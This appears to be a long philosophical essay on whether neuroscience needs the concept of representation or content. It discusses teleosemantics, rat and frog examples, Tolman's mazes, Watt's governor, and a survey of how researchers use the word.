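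In the example with four cells, suppose damage raises the delay between A and C from 30 to 60 milliseconds. The sequence through C then takes 80 milliseconds, so the rat goes past the pond and walks 7 metres instead of 5. If the delay rises only to 45 milliseconds, the sequence takes 65 milliseconds and the rat still chooses correctly. So the rat's success depends on how closely the map matches the terrain, but the match only has to be close enough for the task.

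Facchin replies that a gun would pass the same test. The less closely the position of the firing pin matches the position of the trigger, the more often the gun fires at random. If matching the trigger counts as accuracy, then the pin's accuracy is causally relevant to the gun's success, but the pin still doesn't represent anything. Facchin also mentions beliefs that help people because they are false. Some research suggests that people benefit from being slightly too optimistic, and their beliefs are certainly representations. These examples show that we can't identify representations just by checking whether accuracy leads to success.

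The damaged map is also limited as evidence because slowing a signal changes the brain, so a critic could say that the delay alone explains the rat's detour. Changing the surroundings while leaving the brain as it is would be more revealing. Suppose the path from home to the tree grows from 3 metres to 6 while the rat is asleep. The rat's cells have not changed, so it sets off towards the tree as usual, but it now walks 8 metres when it could have walked 7. The structure inside its head explains which way it goes, but to explain whether that way is shorter, we also need to know how the structure corresponds to the paths outside.

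This shows that the correspondence matters, but not that content does. Lee and Calder discuss an objection by Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, who accept that structural similarity helps cause success but deny that it amounts to content. Claims about how similar two objects are can be true or false, but it doesn't follow that either object has content about the other, just as one twin's face can match the other's without being about it.

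Lee and Calder answer that a structure must also play the right part in a task, since similarity alone isn't enough. When success depends on how well an inner structure matches the surroundings, calling the structure accurate or inaccurate describes that dependence, just as it does with a hiker's map. If critics insist that only people and their artefacts can have real content, Lee and Calder are willing to call the rat's version "schmontent", since science would lose almost nothing by renaming it. The offer is reasonable, but Egan could accept it too, by treating "schmontent" as another name for the fact that the delays match the paths.

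The dispute would be about more than a name if what the map is *about* made a further difference. Lee and Calder distinguish the map's content, which might be the layout of the maze where a rat learned it, from its target, which is the maze the rat is in now. Suppose we move the rat to a second maze with paths of the same lengths. Its success depends only on whether the delays match the paths it is walking on, so it will do equally well whether we say its cells represent the first maze, the second maze or any maze with that layout.

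If rats plan routes as Shea supposes, their maps need a structure that corresponds to their surroundings and that later processes in the brain use. Shea can say that this exploited correspondence gives the map its content, which would make content part of the explanation. This is more convincing than the similar claim about the frog, because the rat uses the relations among its cells each time it plans a route, whereas the frog's cell can trigger a snap without any such relations. But if content is meant to be more than an exploited correspondence, place cells give no reason to think the rat needs it.

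## Can success, error and action on absent things be explained without content?

A rat with an accurate map of a maze gets to the food, and a rat with a bad one often doesn't. Shea thinks content is worth positing because it helps explain contrasts like this. A correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds, and a misrepresentation explains why it fails. Someone's belief that it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is explains both why they miss their train and why they reach the platform about fifteen minutes after it has gone. Shea claims only that content gives us a better explanation of such things than we would have without it, not that we couldn't explain them in any other way.

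### Why the frog gets fed

In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) compares a theory of how a brain processes information to a wiring diagram, which shows how inputs change inner states and how those states produce movements. Labelling parts of the diagram with contents doesn't change the wiring. But the wiring would be the same wherever the animal was, so we can't learn from the diagram how well the animal will do in a particular place.

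Suppose a frog always catches what it snaps at. Beside a pond, 90 of its 100 targets are flies, so it catches 90 flies. We then move it to a tank where someone is dragging pellets about, and only 10 of its next 100 targets are flies, so it catches 10. The frog's cells and tongue work just as before, so a description of the frog alone can't explain why it is now going hungry. If the cells represent flies, we can say that their representations were correct 90 times at the pond and 10 times in the tank.

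This explanation depends on what the cells represent. If they represent small dark moving things, their representations were accurate every time in both places, so accuracy doesn't explain the frog's hunger. Shea makes this objection to Neander's theory, which ties content to what an animal can tell apart.

We also need a standard by which going hungry counts as failure. *Teleosemantics*, the family of theories that includes Millikan's, takes this standard from what a state is for, which usually depends on evolution or learning. Millikan treats honeybees the same way as frogs. A dance with two seconds of vertical waggling might send other bees 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, flying there fed the hive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means that there is nectar at that spot. It doesn't just mean that there is nectar somewhere, because other dances sent bees to other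 places.

Shea gives the frog's cells specific contents for a similar reason. Each cell sends the tongue to a different spot, so each represents something like a fly at that spot. The content doesn't include being small and dark, because selection is a causal process, and ancestral frogs survived by eating nutritious things, whatever their colour. Shea accepts that this doesn't decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and thinks we shouldn't expect more exact content in such a simple system.

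A critic can accept all of this except the word "content". The frog did well at the pond because 90% of the things that set off its cells there were flies. That is a fact about the cells and their surroundings, and it explains the frog's success whether or not we call it content. Egan can put it in the ecological component of her theory.

Shea replies that a critic who lists the correlations and the history separately misses that they tend to go together. Evolution and learning favour outcomes that animals can produce reliably, and animals often do this by keeping track of their surroundings. A critic who recognises this pattern but won't call it representation has, in Shea's view, conceded everything that matters. That is a fair answer to someone who objects only to the word. But it also means that the argument from success supports only the pattern, so it doesn't help a realist who thinks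 content is something more.

Shea does not count every useful correlation as content. In a gun, a single chain of causes runs from the finger to the bullet, so an explanation that mentioned content would only relabel the causal one. But a monkey that has learned to choose the larger of two collections may see or hear the objects, in any number of arrangements, and reach for them with many different movements. These occasions have little in common except the number of objects and which collection the monkey takes. Shea compares watching only an animal's limbs to watching a teenager's thumbs on a phone without seeing the game. This is a good reason to describe behaviour in terms of distant things, but a causal generalisation can mention them too.

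### Does success depend on the past?

In The Brains Blog's *Anxiety about the internal*, the philosopher Anne Jaap Jacobson says that evolutionary history is irrelevant to tracing the neural path from a frog's sight of a speck to the movement of its tongue. She allows that we can explain an action without naming its causes, as we often do when we mention people's desires. A birthday cake's ingredients might give the recipient a rash, while its being a perfect present depends on the social setting.

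In a well-known thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The copy has Davidson's abilities, but it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so most versions of teleosemantics imply that at first none of its states has content. *What really lives in the swamp?* imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and the copy to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both teams would use the same methods, and their explanations of memory and navigation would work equally well. The paper concludes that such explanations don't rely on a history of selection. It compares this reasoning to removing part of an animal's brain, finding that the animal performs a task as well as before, and inferring that it wasn't using that part.

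Shea answers that without a history there may be nothing to count as success. Two creatures might come into existence by chance, one that reliably catches moving objects and another that reliably reaches a little to one side, so that the objects glance off its hand. Each does what it is disposed to do equally well, even though we want to say that the second keeps missing. Once the creatures had lived for a while, learning and staying alive would begin to give them functions.

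The swamp paper reasonably responds that scientists can explain a pattern of behaviour without first deciding that it counts as success in the evolutionary sense. But if success is just whatever outcome the scientist wants to explain, error depends partly on the scientist's question, much as Egan says. A realist who wants animals' errors to be independent of anyone's interests therefore has a reason to keep history in the account, even though it makes no difference to how an animal works today.

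### Tracking, and failing to track

In *What Are Neural Representations?*, Hacohen (2022) tries to account for error without appealing to history. On this view, a neural state represents something if it has the function of tracking that thing. A component's function is whatever capacity of it is cited in a successful explanation of an ability of the larger system. So a state represents something only relative to an explanation.

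Hacohen's example is the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we move our heads. As the head turns, fluid in the canals of the inner ear lags behind and bends tiny hair cells. This changes the firing of nerve fibres that run to the brain, and the brain turns the eyes the other way. The usual explanation of the reflex cites the fibres' ability to track the head's velocity, so relative to that explanation they represent head velocity. The fibres also track the movement of the fluid and the bending of the hair cells, and the reflex depends on these too. Hacohen thinks the fibres count as representing head velocity, rather than either of these, only because of the explanation.

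Suppose the head turns right at 30 degrees a second. If the eyes turn left at 30 degrees a second, the gaze stays still. But if the fibres fire as they normally would for a turn of 20 degrees a second, the eyes will turn left at only 20, and the image will slide across the retina at 10 degrees a second:

slip = actual head velocity − head velocity that normally goes with this firing

The failure is as large as the error. This is as neat a case as any of misrepresentation explaining failure, but the formula contains only velocities, so a critic can call the difference a mismatch rather than a misrepresentation.

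A healthy ear goes wrong in this way when someone spins on a chair at a constant speed for long enough. The fluid catches up with the canals, and the fibres return to their resting rate although the head is still turning. When the chair stops, the fluid keeps moving for a while, and the eyes drift as if the head were turning the other way. We can predict the eyes' movements better from the fluid's motion than from the head's. But we have to mention the head to explain why the reflex normally keeps the gaze steady and why it now doesn't. Hacohen explains misrepresentation as a particular component's failure to do what components of its type do, which fits a damaged ear better than this case, because the same error occurs in every healthy ear.

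The brain can also correct the reflex. When people first put on magnifying spectacles, they see the world slide about as they turn their heads, but with practice their eyes turn faster. Here, unlike in the frog's case, error helps to explain a lasting change in the brain. But the slipping of the image drives that change, and it is an ordinary cause. The brain doesn't have to compare its estimate of the head's velocity with the actual velocity.

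### Tolman's mazes

The fly and the moving head are present, so they can act on the nervous system. Behavior looks harder to explain without content when an animal acts on something that isn't there, and Edward Tolman's experiments on rats are the classic evidence that animals do this.

Tolman emphasized a 1929 study by Hugh Blodgett, in which hungry rats ran through a maze with six junctions once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third, and another from the seventh. Until they found food, the rats in the last two groups kept making many wrong turns and seemed to be learning little. Soon after they first found it, their errors dropped sharply. They had apparently been learning the layout all along without having any reason to use it. This is now called *latent learning*, and it is hard to explain if rats learn only when a reward strengthens a habit.

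In 1946 Tolman, Benjamin Ritchie and Daniel Kalish tested whether rats know where food is or only how to get there. The rats learned to cross a round table, leave it by an alley and follow several turns to the food. The experimenters then blocked the alley and offered 18 paths that fanned out from the table. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), a rat that had learned only a habit should choose a path close to the old one, such as path 9 or 10, while a rat with something like a map should choose one that pointed towards the food, such as path 6. More rats chose path 6 than any other, though only about a third of them did.

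Tolman's other well-known maze was a cross. According to UTEP's *Edward Tolman*, both mazes tested whether rats learn places or responses. In the cross, some rats always found food in the same place, wherever they started, and others always found it by turning the same way. All eight rats in the first group learned within eight trials, while five of the eight in the second group still hadn't learned after 72.

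Tolman concluded in 1948 that the rat's brain turns sensory input into "a tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment" (quoted in Mapping as Process' *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans*). Some of these maps might cover only a narrow strip along the route and others a wider area, but Tolman thought the difference would show only when something in the surroundings changed.

The result with the 18 paths is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. A lamp stood near the food, so the rats may have headed for the light. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* warns that psychology textbooks make the result look final by leaving out the follow-up studies. It notes that some researchers have argued for giving up the idea that mammals form cognitive maps. Tolman also may not have meant by "map" what later psychologists did. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's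 Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading the 1948 article in the light of later psychology badly distorts it.

Latent learning doesn't depend on the lamp. Blodgett's rats must have kept something from the days without food that differed according to the layout of the maze, which is good evidence for a vehicle. A critic of content can say that what they kept is a lasting causal mediator, like the lift button that stays lit. But the rats also combined what they learned about the layout on the early days with their later discovery of the food. If the food had appeared at a different junction, they should have used the same knowledge of the layout to go there instead. To predict where they would go, we have to know which parts of the inner state correspond to which parts of the maze.

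Otto Tinklepaugh, who worked with Tolman at Berkeley, reported a more striking case in 1928. A monkey watched someone hide a piece of banana under a cup. The experimenter then secretly replaced the banana with lettuce. Monkeys readily ate lettuce if they had seen it being hidden, but this monkey left it alone and searched around the cup, and sometimes shrieked. We could say that the banana left a state in the monkey's brain, that lettuce didn't match it, and that the mismatch set off the search. Presumably a banana would have matched, since finding one would have ended the search. A critic can avoid the word "content" by spelling out what produces the state, what conflicts with it and what would end the search, but has then more or less stated when the monkey's expectation would have been correct.

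### Problems that seem to need representations

By the early 1990s, some researchers were citing working robots and simulated insects to argue that intelligent behaviour needs few inner representations or none. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, replied that these systems had faced the wrong sort of problem. They called a problem *representation-hungry* if the agent has to deal with things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, as when planning a holiday, or has to treat things alike although they share no simple physical feature, as when picking out the valuable objects in a room. Clark and Toribio thought that "sceptical rhetoric outpaces both evidence and argument", but they also thought the sceptics had shown that representation comes in many degrees and types.

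Action on an absent thing isn't, by itself, a good test of whether an explanation needs content. A plant that turns its leaves overnight towards the coming sunrise acts on a sun that isn't there, and its internal clock can explain this. A past event can also leave a physical trace that affects behaviour now.

Merely possible things are harder to explain this way. Suppose a rat chooses between two routes it has never taken. Neither journey has left a trace, so the rat must somehow combine traces of other journeys. Place cells sometimes fire in sequence while a rat is resting. Shea points out that this firing can't be a report of where the rat is, and isn't an instruction to go anywhere either. Each cell may just contribute a place to a larger representation, as a name does to a sentence. Or its content may be something like "suppose you were at this spot".

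The critic can still explain the order in which the cells fire by saying that one excites the next, without appealing to suppositions. But to explain how resting activity could help the rat choose a good route, the critic has to mention the places that the cells correspond to, although the rat isn't at any of them. The correspondence plays the same part in the explanation as it did for the frog, except that the rat's cells fire without the places being present, while the frog's needed a fly to set them off.

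As for valuable objects, the monkey that chooses the larger collection is a modest example, since collections of the same size can look and sound very different. The reply is the same as the one to Shea, that a causal generalisation can cover all the cases.

### The governor

The sceptics' favourite example comes from James Watt's steam engines, which had to turn a wheel at a steady speed although the steam pressure and the number of machines the wheel was driving kept changing. The philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two ways to keep the speed steady. In the first, a computer would measure the wheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the steam valve, move it, and start again. The computer would need inner states that stood for the speed and for the adjustment to the valve.

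Watt's governor does none of this. It just has the two weighted arms that close the valve as they swing outwards, hinged to an upright spindle that the engine turns. At a steady speed,

cos θ = g / (*l*Ω²)

where θ is the angle between each arm and the spindle, *l* is the length of the arm, Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 28° at 45 turns a minute, 44° at 50 and 54° at 55. We could read the speed off the arms, so it is tempting to say that their angle represents it.

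But the formula holds only while the speed is steady. The rest of the time, the arms obey

θ″ = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*θ′

where θ′ is the rate at which the angle is changing, θ″ is the rate at which θ′ is changing, and *r* depends on friction. The spindle's speed affects how the arms accelerate and doesn't directly fix where they are. Suppose someone disconnects a loom and the engine speeds up from 50 turns a minute to 55. The arms are still at 44° and only start to rise. As they rise they close the valve, which slows the engine, perhaps before they get anywhere near 54°. The speed and the angle are continually changing each other, and van Gelder thought that this relationship was too subtle for the word "represents" to capture.

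In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) quotes van Gelder's test for representations, which is whether there is "any explanatory utility in describing the system in representational terms". There seems to be none for the governor. William Bechtel has replied that the governor's arms do represent the speed, because the valve uses their angle as a stand-in for it. We can describe the governor that way, and count the lag as an error, but this won't help us predict anything new.

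The governor is also a problem for the argument from success. If the belt that drives the spindle slips, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine races. We could say that the engine races because the governor misrepresents its speed, and this explanation fits Shea's pattern as well as the one about the hungry frog. Shea could exclude the governor because the engine moves the arms by only one route, and the arms control the engine through only one valve. But then the contrast between success and failure isn't enough to show that a system has content.

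The governor in van Gelder's example works because the engine is always turning it. If the spindle stops, the resting arms keep no record of how fast the engine was going. The example shows that a system can control something skilfully without representing it, provided that the two stay connected, but it doesn't explain how Blodgett's rats find food that is several junctions away.

### Covariation without content

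Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than van Gelder. They argue that basic cognition, including most of what animals do and much of what people do, has no content. Like Dretske, they think covariation alone isn't enough for content. The number of rings in a tree covaries with the tree's age, but the rings can't be true or false. Hutto and Myin add that nobody has explained how covariation could give rise to conditions of truth or accuracy.

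Teleosemantics is meant to supply what is missing by appealing to biological function. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution gave the frog a mechanism for responding to flies, and that the frog's behaviour is directed at flies. But they deny that the frog therefore represents them *as* flies, or as anything else. Natural selection favoured frogs that ate certain things, regardless of how those things were described.

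Shea's point about causes answers part of this. Flies fed the ancestral frogs because they were nutritious, so even if every small dark speck near the pond had been a fly, it would still be wrong to say that selection favoured eating specks. This is a reason to prefer one description of the frog's target to another. It doesn't show that the frog has any way of thinking about its target, but Shea's theory doesn't require that. Shea uses "correctness" to mean only the condition under which a state helps the animal do what it has the function of doing. Hutto and Myin are right that this is much less than the truth of a sentence. Whether it is too little to count as content depends partly on what we want to use the word "content" for.

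Hutto and Myin's view has more difficulty explaining action on absent things. They accept that past experience changes an animal and affects what it does later, even when the original object has gone. They also think that some remembering and imagining can re-enact earlier experience without having content. This would explain how a rat repeats a familiar journey, but a rat that uses its knowledge of a maze to reach food in a new place is not simply re-enacting earlier experience. Hutto and Myin could say that the rat's brain has a structure that corresponds to the maze and that this is still not content, but then they are relying on the same correspondence that Shea uses to explain the rat's success.

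### One outcome by many routes

The states in all these examples are supposed to represent how things are, or might be. Ward asks about *directive* states, which shape what a system does, such as desires and motor commands. Some directive states are plainly not representations. The heart's contractions send oxygen round the body, but they don't represent where the blood should go. Ward thinks a motoneuron, a nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract, merely triggers the contraction. Such triggers are the directive counterpart of Ramsey's receptors.

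The same state of the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, may lead a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from a different starting position, depending on the object's shape and how slippery it is. According to Ward, saying that the state represents grasping helps to explain how the monkey gets the same result in such varied conditions. A directive state is a representation if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and could produce that outcome through different behaviours. The contribution is specific if small changes in the state would make small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep us balanced while we throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they contribute to many other actions in the same way.

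The state only has to be *able* to work through different behaviours. If a monkey has always grasped things the same way, but would use other fingers if it lost a finger, its premotor state still counts. The governor's arms don't count, because they can move the valve only by pushing the same linkage.

The account depends on how we count behaviours. A heart can beat 80 times a minute or 90, and a motoneuron can release its chemical signal at different points on a muscle. If these count as different behaviours, the heart and the motoneuron are both representations after all. Ward suggests that the explanatory context might settle how finely to divide behaviour, but admits that whether a state is a representation would then depend on the context too. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only when the later system that uses the state treats them differently, though Ward acknowledges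 that this could be circular.

Even if we could count behaviours properly, some simple devices might meet both of Ward's conditions. Imagine a thermostat that turns on either a gas boiler or an electric heater, whichever is working. Moving its dial from 19 degrees to 20 makes the room one degree warmer with either heater, so the dial's position seems to meet both conditions. That may not be absurd, since people do use the dial to tell the heating what to do. But we can explain how the room gets warm by describing the switch and the two heaters, whether or not the dial's position means anything to the thermostat.

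Ward says that when a state always prompts the same behaviour, "a straightforward causal explanation will do". But the conditions for being a directive representation are also causal. We can predict that a monkey with an injured finger will use another one whether we say "this state leads to grasping, by whatever movements will work" or "this state represents grasping". Either way, the explanation has to mention the outcome. We couldn't predict what the injured monkey will do from a list of the muscles that contracted on earlier occasions, because the movements change and only the grasp stays the same.

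### What resists deletion

The deletion test therefore gives different results depending on what we want to explain. We can explain a single movement by a frog, an eye or a governor without mentioning content, because the inner state's causes and effects account for the movement. To explain why the movement succeeds or fails, we also have to mention how the inner state is related to the world. But we can treat that relation as a correlation or a match, and the governor shows that such a relation needn't amount to content.

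Content is hardest to remove from explanations of what Blodgett's rats and Tinklepaugh's monkey did. They acted on things that weren't there, by combining separate experiences or by rejecting what they found instead. A causal account of their behaviour has to specify what the inner state stands in for, how later processes use it, and what would count as a mismatch. For Shea, much of this is what it means for a state to have content. Egan can still say that the causal account came first and the content is a summary of it. But while removing the summary made the explanation of the frog simpler, here everything in it would have to be put back at greater length.

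## What does the dispute change in neuroscience practice?

People who argue over whether brain activity should be called "representation" tend to assume that neuroscientists mean something definite by the word. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tested this assumption by surveying researchers.

### Faces, houses and a seven-point scale

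The philosophers Favela and Machery sent out 14,338 invitations and advertised the survey online. In all, 736 people completed it, and the analysis covered the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers among them. Participants read about a fictional experiment in which researchers recorded from someone's fusiform face area while the person looked at pictures of faces and other things, such as houses. They then rated six descriptions of the brain's response from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), without having to define "representation". Three descriptions concerned meaning: the response represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it. Two were causal: the brain responds to the stimulus, or processes it. The last was that the response carries information about the stimulus.

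Every participant completed four preregistered studies of this kind. In three of them, Favela and Machery randomly gave each participant one of two versions of the story.

| What differed between the versions | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|
| The recording came from a single neuron, or from the whole area | None found |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces (a shift of 0.3 standard deviations). For neuroscientists the shift was 0.1, which may be chance |
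| Participants read only that the response went with faces, or also that the area belonged to a wider network | None found |

In the fourth study, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree that the area had misrepresented anything.

A very large majority of participants said that cognition involves representations. But neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that this particular response represented faces, and their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two camps. They did agree that the area responded to faces and carried information about them. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would treat all six descriptions alike and accept talk of misrepresentation, but both predictions failed.

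Favela and Machery conclude in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* that the concept is unclear and confused. They call it unclear because researchers seem to have no firm view about what makes a brain state a representation, and confused because researchers don't distinguish representations from natural signs like smoke, even though only representations can be wrong.

However, the neutral answers could reflect reasonable caution rather than confusion. The fictional experiment didn't interfere with the face area, so participants knew what the area responded to but not whether anything used the response. They read that the area belonged to a network, but that doesn't show its response was used. Someone with a strict standard for representation should neither agree nor disagree on this evidence. When a reader of the summary suggested that scientists might want to know much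 more about what a brain area is doing before they say its response is a mistake, Machery conceded that the data couldn't exclude this. His only counterargument was that the face area is well known for processing faces, so responding to a house doesn't seem to be its function. The survey is good evidence of hesitation among researchers but weaker evidence of confusion.

Favela and Machery worry that an imprecise concept of representation leads to disputes nobody can settle. For example, brain scans show that areas involved in movement and perception sometimes become active when people retrieve a concept. Some researchers think this activity is part of the concept, while critics call it incidental. A clearer definition of representation might help, but so would disrupting those areas to see whether people can still use the concept, which researchers could do without agreeing on what "represents"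 means.

### Reform it, drop it or leave it alone

In 2023 Favela and Machery stayed neutral on whether to reform the concept of representation or eliminate it. Their later article, listed by Brain Inspired as *The concept of representation in the brain sciences: The current status and ways forward*, is more tolerant of the concept's vagueness, proposing that it may be useful because it lets people in different fields compare their work. Their example is the word "gene", which molecular and behavioural biologists can use with one another partly because neither side insists on an exact definition.

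Machery explained his change of mind in a podcast discussion, Middlebrooks's *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (2025). He used to like the idea of philosophers improving scientists' concepts, but found that scientists either ignore the improved versions or soon corrupt them. Favela would still prefer to get rid of the word "representation". The other guests were Frances Egan, the philosopher Rosa Cao and John Krakauer, who had each written a commentary on the article.

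In *Where did real representations go*, Krakauer calls tolerance "a sad fate for a concept as deep and important as representation". In the discussion he said that a week on a neurology ward would convince anyone that mental representations exist, because patients lose them. He objects that neuroscientists use the same word for a mere correlation between a neuron and a stimulus. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had little use for the word when he studied the stretch reflex, and nobody needs to say that a muscle sensor represents the muscle's length. Krakauer thinks researchers who find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex say "represents" because their subjects are doing something that looks more like thinking.

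Krakauer's standard for what counts as a representation is very strict. In an abstract for a talk in Pittsburgh, he says that representation is something for science to explain, and that most intelligent behaviour does without it. His example is an arctic fox, which survives on ice without wondering what ice is. In the podcast he added that a memory is only stored information until someone recalls and uses it, and only then becomes a representation. Machery objected that a map of Paris is still a map if he buries it in his garden. That is true of maps, but Krakauer thinks a memory has to change its format before anyone can use it. Cao replied more convincingly that if the brain has an established way of retrieving the memory, the stored version is already very different from unstructured information. On Krakauer's usage, researchers looking for engrams would have to say they are looking for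 something that can become a representation.

Cao agrees with much of Krakauer's diagnosis but would let neuroscientists keep using the word "representation". In systems neuroscience it often means just the shape of some neural activity, while people trained in computer science use it for anything that carries information about a stimulus. Cao sees no harm in this as long as nobody switches between meanings mid-argument. But this does happen, for instance when philosophers read that there are neural representations and conclude that science has vindicated the representations we are aware of having.

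Egan thinks that neuroscientists use the loaded word "representation" as a gloss on something causal or informational, and that the gloss also helps them justify their research to grant committees. People who study digestion don't need such a gloss, because nobody expects the stomach's outputs to be rational given its inputs. Egan admits that neuroscientists sometimes misuse the word badly.

Machery replied that the survey counts against this, because participants would have been equally comfortable with "represents" and "responds to" if the two meant the same thing. Krakauer answered that a questionnaire makes people notice a distinction they ignore at work. That seems plausible, and it suggests looking at what scientists write when philosophers aren't questioning them. Machery pointed out that Krakauer's remark about Sherrington implies a testable prediction. If researchers use "represents"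 more often in papers on the prefrontal cortex than in papers on the spinal cord, even when their methods and results are alike, then they are choosing the word because of the ability under study, not because of what they found.

### What the word does for someone building a model

In a *Commentary* (2023) on the survey, Richmond accepts that scientists are unsure which brain activity counts as a representation, but argues that concepts have uses in science besides classification. For example, engineers use the mathematics of fluids to model traffic, and we wouldn't learn much about this practice by asking them how strongly they agree that traffic is a fluid. Richmond also suspects that participants may have been cautious because they know philosophers are particular about the word "representation".

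Richmond's own account focuses on how scientists use the concept of representation. Suppose you find an unfamiliar computer on a beach. If you guess that it adds, and treat its voltages as standing for 1s and 0s, the rules of addition give you a model of how the voltages should affect one another, which you can check. Researchers studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, in much the same way. When they disagreed about how one of its parts worked, they debated which astronomical relationship it represented.

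According to Richmond, neuroscientists use the environment to model the brain. For example, certain low-level visual features tend to occur with faces. If the brain reliably moves from a state that correlates with those features to a state that correlates with faces, then the relation between features and faces is a rough model of what the brain does. Edges, shapes and the arrangement of eyes and mouth suggest what the steps in between might be.

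On this account, calling a response a misrepresentation mostly marks it as a case to leave out of the model. A researcher who wants to know how people usually recognise faces can set aside the brain's face response to an electrical outlet. Another who thinks the mistake reveals how the mechanism works can study it. Neither has to decide whether the response's true content was "face" or "face-like object".

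Richmond can also explain why researchers argue about what an area represents. Activity in the hippocampus correlates both with a mouse's location and with the direction it is about to turn. But it correlates with the turn only because mice move to one side when preparing to turn, so location gives the better model. On Richmond's view, researchers who say that the hippocampus represents location are recommending that it be modelled that way.

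A realist will ask why the strategy works. Richmond allows that evolution may have given the brain causal structures that mirror the animal's surroundings, and Shea would say that content is this mirroring when the brain exploits it. Richmond doesn't deny that such a property exists, only that we need it to understand the explanations. He is probably right for someone who just wants a good model, but his answer is less satisfying if we want to know why the strategy succeeds with brains and is hardly worth using on a Watt governor.

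Using the word "represents" may also steer researchers towards one kind of model. Some describe the motor cortex as a set of neurons tuned to features of the body and its surroundings. Others describe it as a system whose activity develops from one state to the next under its own dynamics, generating the commands for a movement. Richmond thinks the two sides are arguing about which models predict and generalise better, and that philosophers should join that argument instead of trying to define representation. But Machery said in the podcast that even an almost empty use of "represents" inclines people towards the first kind of model. Favela, who prefers the second kind, has since debated with the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow whether brains compute at all, in The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026).

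Richmond recommends testing what people can do with a description, as psychologists have done with explanations that mention functions. One could give two groups of neuroscientists the same data, tell one group that an area represents faces and the other that it responds to faces, and ask both to predict the results of new experiments. This would be an experimental version of the deletion test. If the first group predicted better, talk of content would be justified as a tool. Egan could accept that result, since she already thinks that a gloss helps researchers.

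Chirimuuta also thinks talk of representation is useful, because it lets neuroscientists skip the intermediate causes and concentrate on the object in the world. This view is part of a broader account of neuroscience as the study of simplified systems. According to a review of Chirimuuta's book, *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, neuroscientists apply their frameworks to real systems but partly construct what they study by simplifying it. Leaving out the retina and the light is one such simplification. It works only when the object and the intermediate causes occur together, so it fails for the macaque face cells that respond to more general visual features.

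Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, deny that "neural representation" is a defective concept and take its ambiguity as a sign of science in progress. Their view fits the research on number, where people who disagree about what parietal cells represent can still agree on which displays to show next. It fits less well when the ambiguity hides what someone has found. *What are we talking about?*, in The Transmitter, advises scientists to account for all the different ways they use the term. That would take a sentence or two per paper and wouldn't require anyone to settle on a single meaning.

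### Codes, meaning and keeping quiet

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks that a closely related word, "coding", has done real damage. In a 2019 article, *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, he argued that what a neuron is supposed to encode depends on details of the experiment that its firing doesn't carry. An experimenter who has fixed the contrast of a stripe can tell its angle from an edge cell's firing rate, but the rest of the brain has no access to what the experimenter fixed. Brette also objected that a code informs only a reader who already knows what its symbols stand for, whereas an animal has to work out what is around it from how its sensory input changes as it acts. Finally, he argued that neurons affect one another in loops and at particular moments, which fits badly with a one-way sequence from stimulus to code to reader.

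The first objection is partly a demand for better controls. Researchers can sometimes meet it by decoding from many cells at once, as they have done with orientation in V1. The objection about readers is more fundamental because it applies however accurate the decoder is. It resembles Ramsey's worry about putting a little person inside the head, and the demand that researchers show how a later process uses a state.

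Another suggestion is to study what neural activity means to the organism as well as what triggers it. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* describes an example from work by Kevin Mitchell and Potter. The orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, responds differently to identical inputs from the auditory cortex depending on past context and its current state. They regard this as causation that depends on what the incoming activity means. A critic can say that a relay with an adjustable switch would do the same, and that past events merely set the switch. But the case suggests a useful kind of experiment, in which researchers keep the stimulus the same and change its significance for the animal.

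*Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists* (Kording, October 2026) advises neuroscientists to stay out of such arguments most of the time. A quietist about neural representation would go on recording, stimulating and modelling as before, without taking a side on whether the activity really has content. This is sensible when the dispute is over whether the activity represents "fly" or "frog food", since no recording will settle that. But neuroscientists who take no side on content still need to be explicit about whether the brain uses the activity, because that is an ordinary causal question that a paper can get wrong.

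### Redesigning a study of number

Castaldi and colleagues' study of number, which used displays of 6, 10 or 17 dots, shows what each side would want to change. The paper's title describes the finding as "neural codes for number independent of other quantities".

Pohl and colleagues, who include invariance among their four dimensions, would presumably begin by adding local contrast to the analysis. Until someone does, the researchers should write "independent of the four other quantities we tested" rather than "independent of other quantities".

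Someone persuaded by Brette would drop the word "codes" and check how far the result depends on the experiment. Researchers could train a decoder on the blocks in which people attended to the number of dots and test it on those in which they attended to size. If it failed, the relation between the activity and the number would depend on the task, and a later brain process would have to take the task into account to use the activity. Richmond might also test whether the result generalises to sequences of tones. If a model based on number predicted the response to five tones better than a model based on a mixture of number and size, that would be a reason to say that the area represents number.

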